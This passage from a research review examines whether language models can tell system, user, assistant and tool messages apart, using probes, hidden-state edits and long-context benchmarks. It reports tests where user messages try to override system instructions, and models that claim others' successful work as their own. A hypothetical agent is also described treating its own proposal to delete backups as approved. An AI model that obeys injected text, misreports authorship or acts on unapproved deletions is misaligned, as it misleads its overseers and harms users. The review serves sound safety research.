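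Neither baseline accounts for the content of the instructions. In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models pairs of conflicting instructions, such as to answer in JSON or in plain prose. For Llama-3.1-8B, a classifier given only the type of conflict, the phrasing of each instruction and which side gave which instruction predicted which one the model would follow with 80% balanced accuracy. A probe on the hidden states reached 97%. Balanced accuracy and AUC are different measures, so the 80% is not directly comparable with the 0.74. Still, some of the predictive power that Ye and colleagues found may come from the content of the instructions rather than their perceived roles.

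Tests of the eight models also show that the system tag can affect behaviour. Balp-Straffon and colleagues gave each model two instructions in the same order, with the second always in the user message. They put the first in either the system message or the user message, so that only its role changed, and compared how often the model followed it. Placing it in the system message raised compliance by 20 percentage points in gpt-oss-20b and by 45 in Gemma-4-31B. It made almost no difference in two models, one of which has no separate system role in its template, and lowered compliance in three others, by as much as 29 points in Llama-3.1-8B. So even in the model where position dominated the probe's reading, a system tag in its usual place affected which instruction the model followed.

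Most of the fall in Systemness took place within about 100 tokens, so it was not slow erosion. At 5%, Systemness could fall little further over the next 150,000 tokens. The experiment also varied the amount of text before the system prompt, not the amount after it. A system message at the start keeps the same position and hidden states however long the conversation becomes, so any later loss of influence must have another cause, such as attention dilution.

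The position effect should cause trouble as soon as a model reads the later parts of a long system message, or a system message that a harness inserts partway through a conversation. It is unclear how general the effect is, because Ye and colleagues tested only gpt-oss-20b and point out that training on system prompts varies a lot between models. The standard system prompt for gpt-oss-20b also normally comes first, so a copy at token 100 is an unusual input.

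### How training can teach a position shortcut

A model may rely on position to tell roles apart because its training never required a better cue. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9b-it to treat system text as instructions and user text as data. In one example, the system message contained an instruction to classify the answer to a question as a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user message was "What if humans could live forever?" The correct response was "Hypothetical", rather than an answer to the question.

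After the training, the models were much better at ignoring commands in user messages. But when Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the answers stayed largely the same. The models had learned which kinds of task usually appeared as instructions, and they followed those tasks in whichever message they appeared. Adding swapped examples to the training data greatly improved the results.

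The model also used a second shortcut, which depended on the instruction's position. Wang and colleagues told it in the system message to say whether the user's text contained a password, then gave it a user message designed to make it say something else. The model succeeded every time when the password instruction came first. Its success rate fell below 50% when general remarks such as "You are an AI assistant" came before the instruction, but fell much less when they came after it.

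To rule out the remarks' content as the cause, Wang and colleagues replaced them with blank tokens. In another test, they added no text and changed only the position numbers the model received for the instruction. In both tests, the farther the instruction was from the beginning, the more often the model failed to treat it as an instruction. They infer that the model gave special status to whatever came first and treated everything after it, whether system or user text, about equally.

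In the training data, the system message always came before the user message, so position predicted the role as well as the tags did. Wang and colleagues suspect that position was also easier to learn. Pretrained models are good at marking the first tokens of a text, perhaps because of attention sinks, but they have seen few role tags. Fine-tuning the representations of the tag tokens helped little. Leaving a gap of 256 or 512 in the position numbers between the system and user text worked better, probably because it changes the signal on every token, not just at the boundary. The gap weakened the shortcut in both models and barely affected their accuracy on ordinary inputs.

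These were short prompts with two roles and no conversation. In a long chat, the main system message is still first, so this shortcut would still identify it correctly. But position doesn't help distinguish user messages from tool results, which can appear anywhere in an agent's run. To tell them apart, a model has to use the tags or the style.

### What a probe reading means

A probe can identify the source of a text even if the model has no general representation of sources. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026), probes on four open models distinguished system, user, memory and retrieved text with 97.5% to 100% accuracy. However, they were already close to perfect at layer 0, before the model had done much processing, and their accuracy fell to chance without the role markers and delimiters. The probes could therefore have been relying on the chat template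 and the position of the text.

Leong then designed a stricter test for two of the models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. Each prompt attributed an instruction to either the user or a retrieved document, in the first or third person. The role tags, position and wording of the instruction were identical or balanced across conditions. Probes trained and tested on the same grammatical person were 95% to 100% accurate, but they were equally good at separating two phrases with the same source, such as "I am instructing you" and "I hereby order". Probes trained on one grammatical person and tested on the other scored only 33% to 54%, against a chance level of 50%.

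Accuracy at the earliest layer also exceeded a limit Leong had set in advance for halting the analysis. The test therefore provides no evidence that these models represent a text's source separately from the words that announce it, but it does not rule this out.

Ye and colleagues' probes are less vulnerable to this criticism because they were trained on identical passages and carried over to real conversations. High Userness for user-style text in a tool result shows that style dominates along the direction the probe measures, but the model could still represent the tag along another direction. Training a second probe on the same user-written sentences under user tags and under tool tags would test this. If that probe easily separated the two cases, the model would still have the correct label, and the question would be why it does not use it.

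It is also unclear whether the signal that role probes measure affects models' behaviour. Mogford repeated the main experiments on gpt-oss-20b and could not determine whether the signal causes the behaviour or only accompanies the real cause. One of the original paper's authors replied that the probe directions are downstream measurements of the role feature, not the vector that causes the behaviour. The author's argument that role confusion has causal effects is instead based on changes to the text.

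A direction in a model's activations can distinguish two behaviors well without giving much control over them. Balp-Straffon and colleagues identified the direction that best separated cases where Llama-3.1-8B followed the system from cases where it followed the user. Adding it to the model's activations raised compliance with the system instruction only from 13.2% to 15.6%, while a different direction, the average of four separately trained probes, raised it to 53%. There is more direct causal evidence about how models represent their own messages. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a "self-index" that can make a model claim a user's message as its own.

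Models may not keep a lasting record of what each speaker said. *Slot Machines* (2026) examined conversations in which the user and the assistant took turns describing characters, and found no "user slot" or "assistant slot" that stayed the same across turns. Information from the user persisted further into later turns, but as a stronger signal rather than in a separate place. If this is typical, a model has to work out who said something from traces in the message itself rather than from a running list.

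### Representations that flip during a conversation

Using a probe late in a conversation brings another risk: the direction it reads may no longer mean the same thing. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, demonstrated this with factual truth. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate correct from incorrect answers to yes/no questions. For each question q, with correct answer a⁺ and incorrect answer a⁻, they compared the probe's scores φ and added up the differences:

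margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

A positive margin means the probe scores the correct answers as more factual. The margin became negative after the model was told it was "opposite day" and shown a few reversed answers. Lampinen and colleagues therefore included opposite-day examples in the training data so that the probe would not simply follow whatever answer the situation called for.

Even this probe flipped in longer conversations. In one, the model appears to talk about the spiritual power of chakras and ends by describing itself as a god. By the end, the probe scored false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones, and the model's accuracy on these questions had fallen from 77.8% to 0%. On general science questions, the margin between the probe's scores for true and false answers stayed roughly the same and accuracy fell only from 99% to 95%, so conversation length alone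 cannot explain the flip.

Replaying a script from another source had much the same effect as a conversation the model wrote itself, but a clearly fictional science-fiction story had little effect. In a staged argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the representations switched depending on which side was speaking. Lampinen and colleagues think the model is adapting to the character it is playing. This character is different from a message role, because both sides of an argument can appear under the assistant tag.

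This is consistent with old hidden states staying fixed, because Lampinen and colleagues repeated their questions at later points, and the model computed new hidden states for them each time, using more of the conversation. They did not test role probes and used only a handful of conversations, but their result is a reason to be cautious when interpreting a fall in Userness after 100 turns. The model might have become less certain of the role, or the probe's direction might have changed its meaning. Repeating the check with neutral, tagged text at the same depth in the conversation would help distinguish these explanations.

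### Could long dialogues blur roles?

Ye and colleagues found that when a user message contains text in the style of the model's reasoning, the text's CoTness starts low and climbs as the text continues. They suggest that the confusion might keep building with longer exposure, but they did not test this.

A related conjecture is that the two sides of a long, ordinary chat become harder for a model to tell apart if it identifies roles partly by style and also picks up the user's style. The model might then mistake one of its own replies for a user's message, or a user's message for its own.

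Models imitate the people they talk to. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had 16 models continue dialogues from language-learning material, film scripts and radio interviews, taking over one speaker's part from the sixth turn. The researchers compared the models' replies with the original human ones on length, function words (such as pronouns and articles), names and the proportion of new words. The models usually adapted to the conversation, often more than people did. In 79% of the comparisons, they reused significantly more of the previous speaker's words than the human speaker had. Instruction-tuned models, the type used in chatbots, generally adapted less than models with only pretraining.

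One finding by Blevins and colleagues counts against the conjecture. People's replies resemble their own earlier turns more than the other speaker's. On most measures, the models' first replies likewise resembled the earlier turns of the person they had replaced more than the other speaker's, so the models were distinguishing between the two speakers. The researchers leave open whether this continues in a free conversation, where the model has no existing speaker to imitate.

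A follow-up used real conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in eight languages. Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, measured how much more likely a feature, such as a negation, is in a reply when the message before it has that feature:

convergence = P(feature in reply | feature in message) − P(feature in reply)

In English, the average adaptation rate for function words was 0.068 for the models and 0.035 for the users. For common nouns, it was 0.442 for the models and 0.141 for the users. The models adapted much more than the users did, but the rate did not consistently increase over conversations of two to ten exchanges. Blevins examined 32 trends and found 10 statistically significant, with some rising and others falling. Blevins notes that a constant rate could still make the two sides more alike over time.

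No published study appears to have tested whether this imitation makes a model confuse roles. It may not affect the features that distinguish the assistant from the user. A reply can repeat all the nouns in a question and still be easy to recognise as the assistant's from its headings, bullet points and polite explanations. Ten exchanges are also too few to show what happens after several hundred.

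A direct test would measure the Assistantness of a model's replies throughout very long conversations, and compare them with versions with the user's messages rewritten to keep the two styles apart. If Assistantness fell only in the original versions, imitation would be the likely cause. Researchers would still need to ask the model who wrote each message to see whether the change in the probe's reading led to mistakes.

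## Experiments that ask models who said what

A role probe shows what an outside classifier can read from a model's hidden states, but the model may be unable to use that information. A more direct test is to ask the model who wrote a message. The few researchers who have tried this found that many models answer badly even in two-message conversations. There is much less evidence on whether the answers get worse as a conversation grows.

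### The same text in three roles

*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* tests turn attribution in 25 open-weight models from 14 developers. The researchers wrote 150 neutral descriptions, such as an account of the entries on a ledger page. The descriptions contained no instructions, role names or words like "I" or "you". Each one opened a conversation as an assistant, user or system message. In a user message, the researchers then asked, "Who wrote the message before this question?" and offered three answers: the model itself, the user or the system.

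The models had not generated any of these texts, so the correct answer depended on how the chat template labelled the message. A model passed if it answered "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for assistant messages than for user messages or system messages. Seven of the 25 passed. The table shows how often they answered "you", along with two models that failed:

| Model | Assistant messages | User or system messages, whichever was higher |
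|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 97% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, after reasoning | 96% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 78% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, answering at once | 77% | 7% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 66% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 46% | 3% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Distill-Qwen-9B | 35% | 12% |
| EXAONE-4.0.1-32B | 17% | 5% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash, answering at once (failed) | 55% | 54% |
| Gemma-4-31B (failed) | 3% | 0% |

The pass mark was so lenient that EXAONE-4.0.1-32B passed despite failing to identify 83% of its messages as its own. The models that passed were much more likely to make this error than to identify someone else's message as their own. Mistaking a log file for the user would be more dangerous for the file-management agent, but this test can't detect that error because it included no tool messages. The reported rates also cover only the answer "you", so they don't show how often a model confused the user with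 the system.

Some models may have failed because conversations rarely open with an assistant message. The researchers also tested 17 models with a more natural order, in which a user asked for a short description before the text appeared. Five models passed, including Gemma-4-31B, which had previously identified almost none of its messages as its own.

### A mark in the hidden states

To see why some models passed, the researchers compared the hidden states of the same text in different roles. Let D_AU be the distance between its assistant and user versions, and define D_AS and D_US in the same way. Then:

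R_A = D_US / ((D_AU + D_AS) / 2)

R_A is low when the user and system versions are close together and the assistant version is far from both. The researchers calculated the same kind of ratio for the user and system roles. They count a layer as carrying a "self-index" if R_A is the lowest of the three ratios in at least 80% of the 75 texts they set aside for testing. A model has a self-index if at least one layer after the first third of its layers carries one.

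All seven models that recognised their own messages were among the thirteen that had a self-index. If the two properties were unrelated, the chance of this would be 0.004. That calculation treats the models as independent, but the seven include two gpt-oss models and two from the Qwen3.8 family.

Editing the mark gives stronger evidence. In six of the seven models, the researchers found the eight directions in each layer along which the assistant and user versions of a text differed most. They then changed a hidden state x as follows:

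x ← x + (yB − xB)Bᵀ

Here y is the hidden state of the same text in the other role, and B contains the eight directions. The edit replaces x's values along those directions with y's and leaves the rest of x unchanged.

When assistant messages were given the values from their user versions, every model rarely claimed them, answering "you" at most 7% of the time. The reverse edit made models claim user messages to varying degrees. When Qwen3.8-27B answered immediately, the edit raised its rate of "you" from 4% to about 53%, but in GLM-5.3-Flash it closed only 9% of the gap between user and assistant messages. Edits along eight random directions changed the rate by at most 15 percentage points. The models could still report the last number in the message and multiply two unrelated numbers with at least 93% accuracy, so the edits had not simply damaged them.

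To test whether models use the mark when nobody asks about authorship, the researchers also devised a guessing game in which one player, the setter, thinks of a number and the other guesses it. In one message, the writer says they are the setter. If that message is in the assistant role, the model should reply "Go ahead". If it is in the user role, the model should guess a number.

In a preliminary check with eight games for each role, Qwen3.8-27B, both gpt-oss models and GLM-5.3-Flash played the correct role in every finished game. GLM-5.3-Flash did so even though it identified fewer than half of its messages as its own when asked directly. A model can therefore act on a role that it fails to report, so a wrong answer to "who wrote this?" doesn't prove that the model lacks the information.

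Removing the mark made gpt-oss-120b switch from setter to guesser in every game, but it had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B when that model played without reasoning. No edit pushed a model in the wrong direction. The mark evidently affects which role a model takes, though some models may have other ways of determining it.

### How much depends on formatting

These models identify their own messages partly by a detail of the chat template. When Qwen3.8-27B answers without reasoning, its template starts each earlier assistant message with an empty reasoning block, a pair of tags with nothing between them. Using the template's option to omit the block, with the text and role tags unchanged, cut the rate at which the model attributed its own messages to itself from 79% to 10%. The self-index survived in only nine of the 64 layers, all early. When the model reasoned before answering, it still attributed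 63% of its messages to itself without the block.

The two tokens that the gpt-oss template adds to assistant messages mattered less. Hiding them from all later tokens lowered the rate of "you" from 77% to 61% in gpt-oss-20b and from 97% to 94% in gpt-oss-120b.

All seven models that passed the main test have templates that add something besides the role name to past assistant messages. Such an addition is neither sufficient nor always necessary for passing. The template for GLM-4.6V-Flash also adds an empty reasoning block, but that model could not tell its own messages from anyone else's. Gemma-4-31B passed when the conversation had a natural order, even though its template adds nothing.

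If a harness strips old reasoning partway through a conversation and removes the tags with it, the model might stop recognising its earlier messages.

Training also matters. Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B have the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B, but they lack the self-index and identified 6% or less of their own messages as theirs. The self-index study conjectures that the mark develops when a model trains as an agent, because it then has to keep its own records apart from everything else in the context. Nobody has yet compared a model before and after such training.

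### Supplied and invented words

Psychologists use the term "reality monitoring" for the ability to tell whether a memory came from perception or imagination. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, adapted a standard test of it for six models. In some trials, the user supplied two related words and the model had to copy the second. In others, the user left the second word blank and the model had to invent one. The model then had to label the second word "external" if the user had supplied it or "internal" if the model had invented it.

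This task differs from identifying a message's role. In both cases the model writes the second word in its own reply, so the assistant tag on that reply doesn't show who came up with the word. The model has to check whether the user's message contained a word or a blank.

When the models judged each pair immediately, they identified all the invented words correctly. Their accuracy on supplied words varied. With the copying and the judgement in separate messages, it was 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and 47.9% for Gemma 3 12B. Some errors began when a model wrote a different word instead of copying the supplied one. But of the 129 supplied words that Gemma 3 12B copied correctly in this condition, it identified only 53.5% as supplied, although each pair had appeared just two messages earlier on the user's side.

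In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs, half supplied and half invented, before judging any of them. They then saw only the first word of each pair and had to say where the second had come from. Without feedback, they correctly identified the source of 76% of supplied words on average, but only 38% of invented ones.

Much of the fall from 100% to 38% reflects response bias, a tendency to prefer one answer whatever the evidence, rather than a loss of self-knowledge. After the delay, the models called 76% of supplied words "external", but also 62% of the words they had invented. In the immediate test, most had leaned towards "internal", and a model that always gave that answer would have scored 100% on invented words without remembering anything. People who take similar tests also tend to mistake invented words for supplied ones.

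Signal-detection analysis separates bias from the ability to tell the two kinds of word apart. Let H be the proportion of invented words that a model calls invented, and F the proportion of supplied words that it calls invented. Then:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. If a model guesses or gives the same answer every time, H equals F and d′ is zero. Ranjan and colleagues found that d′ was close to zero for most models without feedback. Llama 3.3 70B was the clear exception, with a d′ of 2.01 on the smaller set of pairs. A model with that d′ and no bias would be about 84% accurate.

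The delayed test was much harder even after allowing for bias. In the immediate test, the models were usually right about supplied words that they had copied correctly. Besides adding a delay, the later test hid the second word, replaced the instructions and required the model to find the right pair among many similar ones. Any of these changes could have made it harder.

In some runs, the models were told after each answer whether it was correct. With this feedback, average accuracy was 57% for both kinds of word, compared with 76% and 38% without it, so the overall average barely changed. Gemma 3 12B's d′ fell to −0.95 with the smaller set. A strongly negative score means that the model could partly distinguish the sources but swapped their labels. Feedback raised Llama 3.3 70B's d′ to 2.28.

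The six models were versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, all released between December 2024 and April 2025. Their scores are a poor guide to newer models, given how much attribution differs between Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.8-27B.

### Who wrote the assistant's messages

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice when someone else has written part of their side of a conversation. They took 198 existing conversations, replaced one assistant message in each with text from another source, and asked 14 models how likely it was that someone had inserted or edited that message.

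Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUC of 0.80, where 0.50 is chance. GPT-4o and two smaller OpenAI models scored below chance, so they tended to rate the original messages as more suspicious than the replacements. The tested models had usually not written the original messages either, so the task was closer to spotting the odd one out than to remembering one's own words. A sudden change of style was often enough to identify the replacement.

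Wang and colleagues also asked models about records of coding-agent runs, including some of the models' own. Several models, notably GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini models, were more likely to claim a run as their own if it had succeeded. Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful run by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and wrote, "I remember the whole thinking process." Claude Opus 4.6 had the opposite bias and disowned most of its own successful runs.

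Formatting misled both the researchers and the models. The researchers' software had inserted hidden tags into GPT-5.2's messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited these tags as a reason for deciding it had not written the messages. Removing the tags substantially changed the attribution rates. Claude Opus 4.5 was good at identifying its own coding runs but close to chance on ordinary chats, and GPT-5.2 showed the reverse pattern. The coding runs and chats differed in style, tools and length, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of length.

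Models rarely used this ability unless asked. When Wang and colleagues asked them only to continue a conversation with a replaced message, fewer than 1% of the replies mentioned tampering. These models could often report a foreign message but continued as normal, unlike GLM-5.3-Flash, which acted on roles it could not report.

G. and Lindsey (2026) found in *From Simulation to Enaction* that a direct question may trigger a process that isn't otherwise running. They first measured entropy, the uncertainty in a model's predictions of the next token. Five chat models had lower entropy when reading their own answers in the assistant role than when reading other models' answers. In OLMo-3 32B, this difference was absent before chat training. It appeared only in the assistant role after supervised training on example replies, and later preference training extended it to user messages and untagged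 text.

They then asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, but started its answer for it with "Haggis is". When asked afterwards, the model usually answered correctly that someone else had written the opening. G. and Lindsey then replaced the stored attention data for the user's request with data from a request to describe haggis, and the model said the opening was its own. Across five topics, the probability it gave to "prefilled" was between 56% and 99% before the replacement. Afterwards it was 16% for one topic and below 1% for the others.

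The replacement worked even after the model had finished its answer. When questioned, the model apparently referred back to the request and compared the answer with what it would have generated. The entropy effect seems to involve a different mechanism, since changing only the components related to entropy and surprise did not change the verdict.

If attribution depends on looking back in this way, attention dilution could make it harder in a long conversation, even if the old hidden states are intact. G. and Lindsey did not test this. They point out that agents read large amounts of tool output between their own messages, and that nobody knows how this affects self-recognition.

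### The little evidence on length

The texts in the self-index study were only 49 to 65 tokens long, and the question came directly after them. The researchers did, however, measure whether the effect of a label fades within a message. They compared the hidden-state differences between two roles in the first and last thirds of the text:

share kept = √(C_last / C_first)

C is the squared size of the part of the difference that texts with different wording share. A value of 1 means the label's effect is as large near the end as near the beginning.

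In Qwen3.8-27B, the difference between assistant and other messages kept 99% of its size, but the difference between user and system messages kept only 50%. The two thirds being compared are about 40 tokens apart. If this model treats tool messages like the other outside roles, it may continue to distinguish its own words but quickly lose the distinction between user and tool messages. That would be a worse problem for an agent than losing track of its own words. However, the researchers didn't measure tool messages, and the fading could level off after the first few dozen tokens.

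Even the high figure for assistant messages gives little reassurance about long ones, because a loss of 1% every 40 tokens, if it compounded, would halve the difference in about 2,800 tokens. In the Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss models, the edits worked mainly through the tokens that close a message, so the mark is useful only if it lasts to the end of the message.

Ranjan and colleagues come closest to varying the length of a conversation, by doubling the number of pairs. This lowered the accuracy of the judgements by roughly 1 to 8 percentage points according to their statistical model, depending on the kind of word and whether there was feedback. Accuracy fell only a little more for invented words than for supplied ones (an odds ratio of 0.91). But most of the models could barely separate the sources even with the smaller set, so their accuracy could not fall much. In Llama 3.3 70B, which could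 separate them, d′ fell from 2.01 to 1.62 without feedback, equivalent to a fall in unbiased accuracy from about 84% to 79%.

The larger set also contained more pairs that could be confused with one another, and Liu's retrieval experiments suggest that such pairs can do more harm than length. Some of the longer conversations may also have exceeded the context length, which Ranjan and colleagues left at the default of Ollama, the program that ran the models. They do not report whether the longer conversations always fitted.

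*SpeakerSleuth* (2026) varied the number of turns more cleanly, in a test of whether audio models can judge if a speaker's voice stays consistent through a dialogue. Increasing the speaker's turns from five to ten lowered average scores by 1.2% to 4.2%, depending on the task. These models compared voices, which are present throughout the recording, whereas a chat model may have only a few tokens at the start and end of each message to show who wrote it.

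No published experiment appears to measure how accurately chat models attribute roles as contexts grow from short to very long. The neutral texts from the self-index study would be a good starting point, but the study's question would need to change, because "the message before this question" can only refer to an adjacent message. An experimenter asking about a message 100,000 tokens back would have to quote or describe it, which would remind the model of it. The guessing game avoids this problem because the model has to find the setter's announcement unaided.

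## What long-context benchmarks show about attribution

Developers routinely use long-context benchmarks to test whether models can find and use information hundreds of thousands of tokens back. Some are built from conversations, but even these may provide only limited evidence about attribution, because a model can usually answer from the wording and order of the messages without identifying who wrote them.

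### Facts in long documents

The simplest design is the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which an experimenter hides a sentence in a long text and asks the model for it. Three well-known benchmarks made this harder. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) varied the position of the relevant document and found that models often underuse information in the middle of a long prompt. RULER (2024) added tasks that require several steps or a count over the whole text, and it can lengthen any task by adding irrelevant material. NoLiMa (2025) worded its questions differently from the hidden facts, so that models could not find the facts just by matching words. In *CORVUS*, Zheng, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite NoLiMa as evidence that a model's usable context may be much shorter than advertised.

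Context rot is the decline in accuracy as an input grows while the difficulty of the task stays fixed. For example, Du and colleagues found that accuracy dropped when they padded maths and exam problems with irrelevant text.

*HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) reproduces a RULER question that shows why such tests provide little evidence about roles. Answering it requires finding the address of the pub whose landlord is Mick Carter, a character in a British soap opera. Document 170 names him as landlord of The Queen Victoria, document 252 gives the pub's address as 46 Albert Square, and more than a thousand other documents are irrelevant. Because the documents and the question all arrive in a single prompt, a model could score 100% even if it could not tell a user from a tool.

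Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* that most research on context rot uses single long inputs. But an agent's context builds up over many turns and from several sources.

### The nth reply to a repeated request

Google introduced multi-round co-reference resolution, or MRCR, in 2024, and OpenAI later released an open version. The task uses a long artificial conversation in which the user asks for many short pieces of writing, and several of the requests are identical. In the last message, the user asks the model to reproduce its reply to one of the identical requests.

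In Mai and Attia's sample item, the user repeatedly writes "write a riddle about cars" among other requests, such as one for a formal letter about erasers. In the final message, the user tells the model to output only the string dejbsyVpvK followed by the sixth riddle about cars. The correct answer copies the riddle exactly. According to EvalScope's *OpenAI MRCR*, a guide to running the test, a conversation contains two, four or eight of these identical requests, called needles.

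An answer without the string scores zero. Otherwise, the score is the similarity between the answer and the correct text:

similarity = 2M / T

M is the number of matching characters and T is the total number of characters in the two texts, so an answer that copies the wrong riddle still gets some credit. If a model picks the right reply in a fraction q of trials, and a wrong reply has an average similarity of r, its score is q + (1 − q)r. If r is 0.1 and there are eight needles, a model that found all the riddles but chose among them at random would score about 21%, and a model that scored 37% would be choosing correctly about 30% of the time.

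Models from early 2025 did badly on MRCR even when they were good at finding facts. With inputs of up to about 128,000 tokens, GPT-4.1 scored 88% on RULER questions that needed one document, 70% on RULER questions that needed two, and 21% on MRCR. The scoring methods differ, but the gap is too wide for that to fully explain it. Liu's retrieval experiments suggest that the gap also arises because the other riddles about cars compete with the right one far more than unrelated text does.

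Scores have since risen steeply. The figures below, all for eight needles, come from OpenAI's announcements *Introducing GPT-5.2* (2025), *Introducing GPT-5.5* and *GPT-6 Astra*, published between December 2025 and September 2026.

| Input tokens | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K–8K | 65.3% | 98.2% | 97.3% | 98.1% | – | – |
| 8K–16K | 47.8% | 89.3% | 91.4% | 93.0% | – | – |
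| 16K–32K | 44.0% | 95.3% | 97.2% | 96.5% | – | – |
| 32K–64K | 37.8% | 92.0% | 90.5% | 90.0% | – | – |
| 64K–128K | 36.0% | 85.6% | 86.0% | 83.1% | – | – |
| 128K–256K | 29.6% | 77.0% | 79.3% | 87.5% | – | – |
| 256K–512K | – | – | 57.5% | 81.5% | 91.5% | 100.0% |
| 512K–1M | – | – | 36.6% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 96.3% |

At 128K to 256K tokens, GPT-5.1 scored not far above the 21% expected from random choice. In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) still described every model's performance as declining towards a million tokens, and GPT-5.4's scores support this. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra showed almost no such decline on this test. Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, thinks OpenAI may have solved one of the field's long-standing problems.

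Not every developer's models showed this improvement by April 2026, when OpenAI reported that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.2% at 128K–256K tokens but 32.2% in the longest band. Small differences between bands mean little, since GPT-5.5 scored higher at 128K–256K than at 64K–128K.

OpenAI also ran these tests at high reasoning settings, which let a model list the matching requests in its private reasoning before it answers. An agent in the middle of a task has no particular reason to make such a list.

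Tests that require a model to combine many parts of the input still show a decline. GraphWalks gives the model a long list of links between the nodes of a network and asks, for example, which nodes it would reach by following the links outwards from a starting node. GPT-5.5 scored 73.7% at 256K tokens and 45.4% at a million. Claude Mythos 5's score fell from 91.1% to 79.4%, according to Anthropic figures quoted by the blog Agentpedia. On an easier task that asks only which nodes link directly to a given one, Mythos 5 scored 97.5% at a million tokens. Longer GraphWalks inputs also describe bigger networks, so part of the decline may come from the problem getting harder rather than from context rot.

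A model could do well on MRCR without tracking roles, even though it has to reproduce something the assistant wrote. Only the user asks for riddles and only the assistant writes them, so the model could ignore the tags, find the sixth "write a riddle about cars", and copy whatever comes next until another request begins. Ye and colleagues found that role probes give almost the same readings when the tags are missing, so models may well be able to work this way. GPT-6 Astra's score of 96.3% shows that it can track the order of messages and where each one starts and stops over hundreds of thousands of tokens. It would need both abilities to attribute an old message correctly, but it could have them and still get the author wrong.

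Roles would matter if the task were changed slightly so that the user also wrote a riddle. For example, the assistant could write riddle A, the user B, and then the assistant C and D. If the final message asks for "the second riddle you wrote", the correct answer is C. A model that ignores roles would give B, while one that loses count would be more likely to give A or D. If B became more common as the conversation grew and the other errors did not, that would be evidence that the model was losing track of roles in particular. This version also avoids quoting the message in the question.

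### Facts from the user and facts from the assistant

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) built *LongMemEval* to test memory across many separate chats. They argued that earlier tests of this kind did not check whether a system remembers what the assistant said. Their 500 questions include one category for details the user mentioned and another for information the assistant provided.

The questions are based on 164 personal attributes, such as commuting habits and pets. A language model drafted a background for an imaginary user, and human experts wrote questions about it and broke each answer down into short statements. A model playing the user then worked each statement into a conversation with an assistant. For instance, the user might ask for help with car insurance and mention in passing that they bought a new car last month. The experts edited these conversations, and software placed them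 among unrelated ones. The standard version has about 115,000 tokens for each question, and a longer one has about 1.5 million.

A test question based on that example could be "When did I buy my car?", and the matching question about what the assistant said could be "Which insurer did you recommend?"

In the 2024 tests, GPT-4o answered 87.0% of questions correctly when it received only the relevant conversations and 60.6% when it received all 115,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. These figures combine all the question types, and both models are now old. *Beyond Recall* (2026) reports recent scores of 68% to 85% for memory systems, which store past conversations and retrieve parts of them. The scores depend on the provider, the model and the version of the test.

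A memory system can discard the record of who said what before the model sees anything. In 2024, ChatGPT and a rival service called Coze both kept a list of facts about the user. Such a list has no obvious place for things the assistant said, such as the name of an insurer it recommended. If a system like this did worse on questions about the assistant's statements, the cause might be what it stored rather than confusion in the model. Storing whole exchanges, each with one user message and one reply, preserves who said what. Wu and colleagues found that this also generally worked better than reducing the exchanges to individual facts.

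Even for a model that reads the full history, a gap between the two categories would not measure attribution, because the facts are presented differently. The simulated users write one or two short sentences at a time, whereas an assistant's recommendation may be the fourth item in a long reply. The question also names the speaker, and the history may contain only one possible answer. If the history mentions a single insurer, a model could name that insurer without tracking who said what.

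A test of attribution needs the user and the assistant to say different things about the same subject. Suppose the user wants to pay no more than €600 a year for insurance, and the assistant replies that €750 would be more realistic. Later, the user asks, "What limit did I give you?" A model that answers €750 has recalled a figure but attributed it to the wrong speaker, while one that answers €540 or can't answer has a memory problem.

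LongMemEval already has a question format that could detect a more dangerous error, in which a model treats its own suggestion as the user's decision. Thirty of its questions rest on a false premise, and the correct response is that the user never gave that information. If the assistant recommended an insurer and the user never replied, the question could be, "Which insurer did I choose?" A model that names the recommended insurer has made this error. The file-management agent would make the same mistake if it proposed deleting the backups and later treated the proposal as approved.

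### Moving one sentence across a role boundary

Conflicting statements reveal role errors, but the two speakers still say different things. A stricter test would assign the same sentence to each speaker in turn. This is easiest at the boundary between two messages, where the experimenter only has to move the tags.

Suppose the file-management agent's conversation contains these two messages:

> (user message begins) Free up some disk space. The 2023 backups are already in the archive. (message ends) (assistant message begins) I will start by listing folders by size. (message ends)

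In the swapped version, the user's message ends one sentence earlier:

> (user message begins) Free up some disk space. (message ends) (assistant message begins) The 2023 backups are already in the archive. I will start by listing folders by size. (message ends)

To compare the user and tool roles, an experimenter could put the same sentence in the user's message in one version and in the first tool result in the other, keeping the words and their order the same. The short tool call in between would shift the sentence by perhaps 30 tokens, which hardly matters in a long context.

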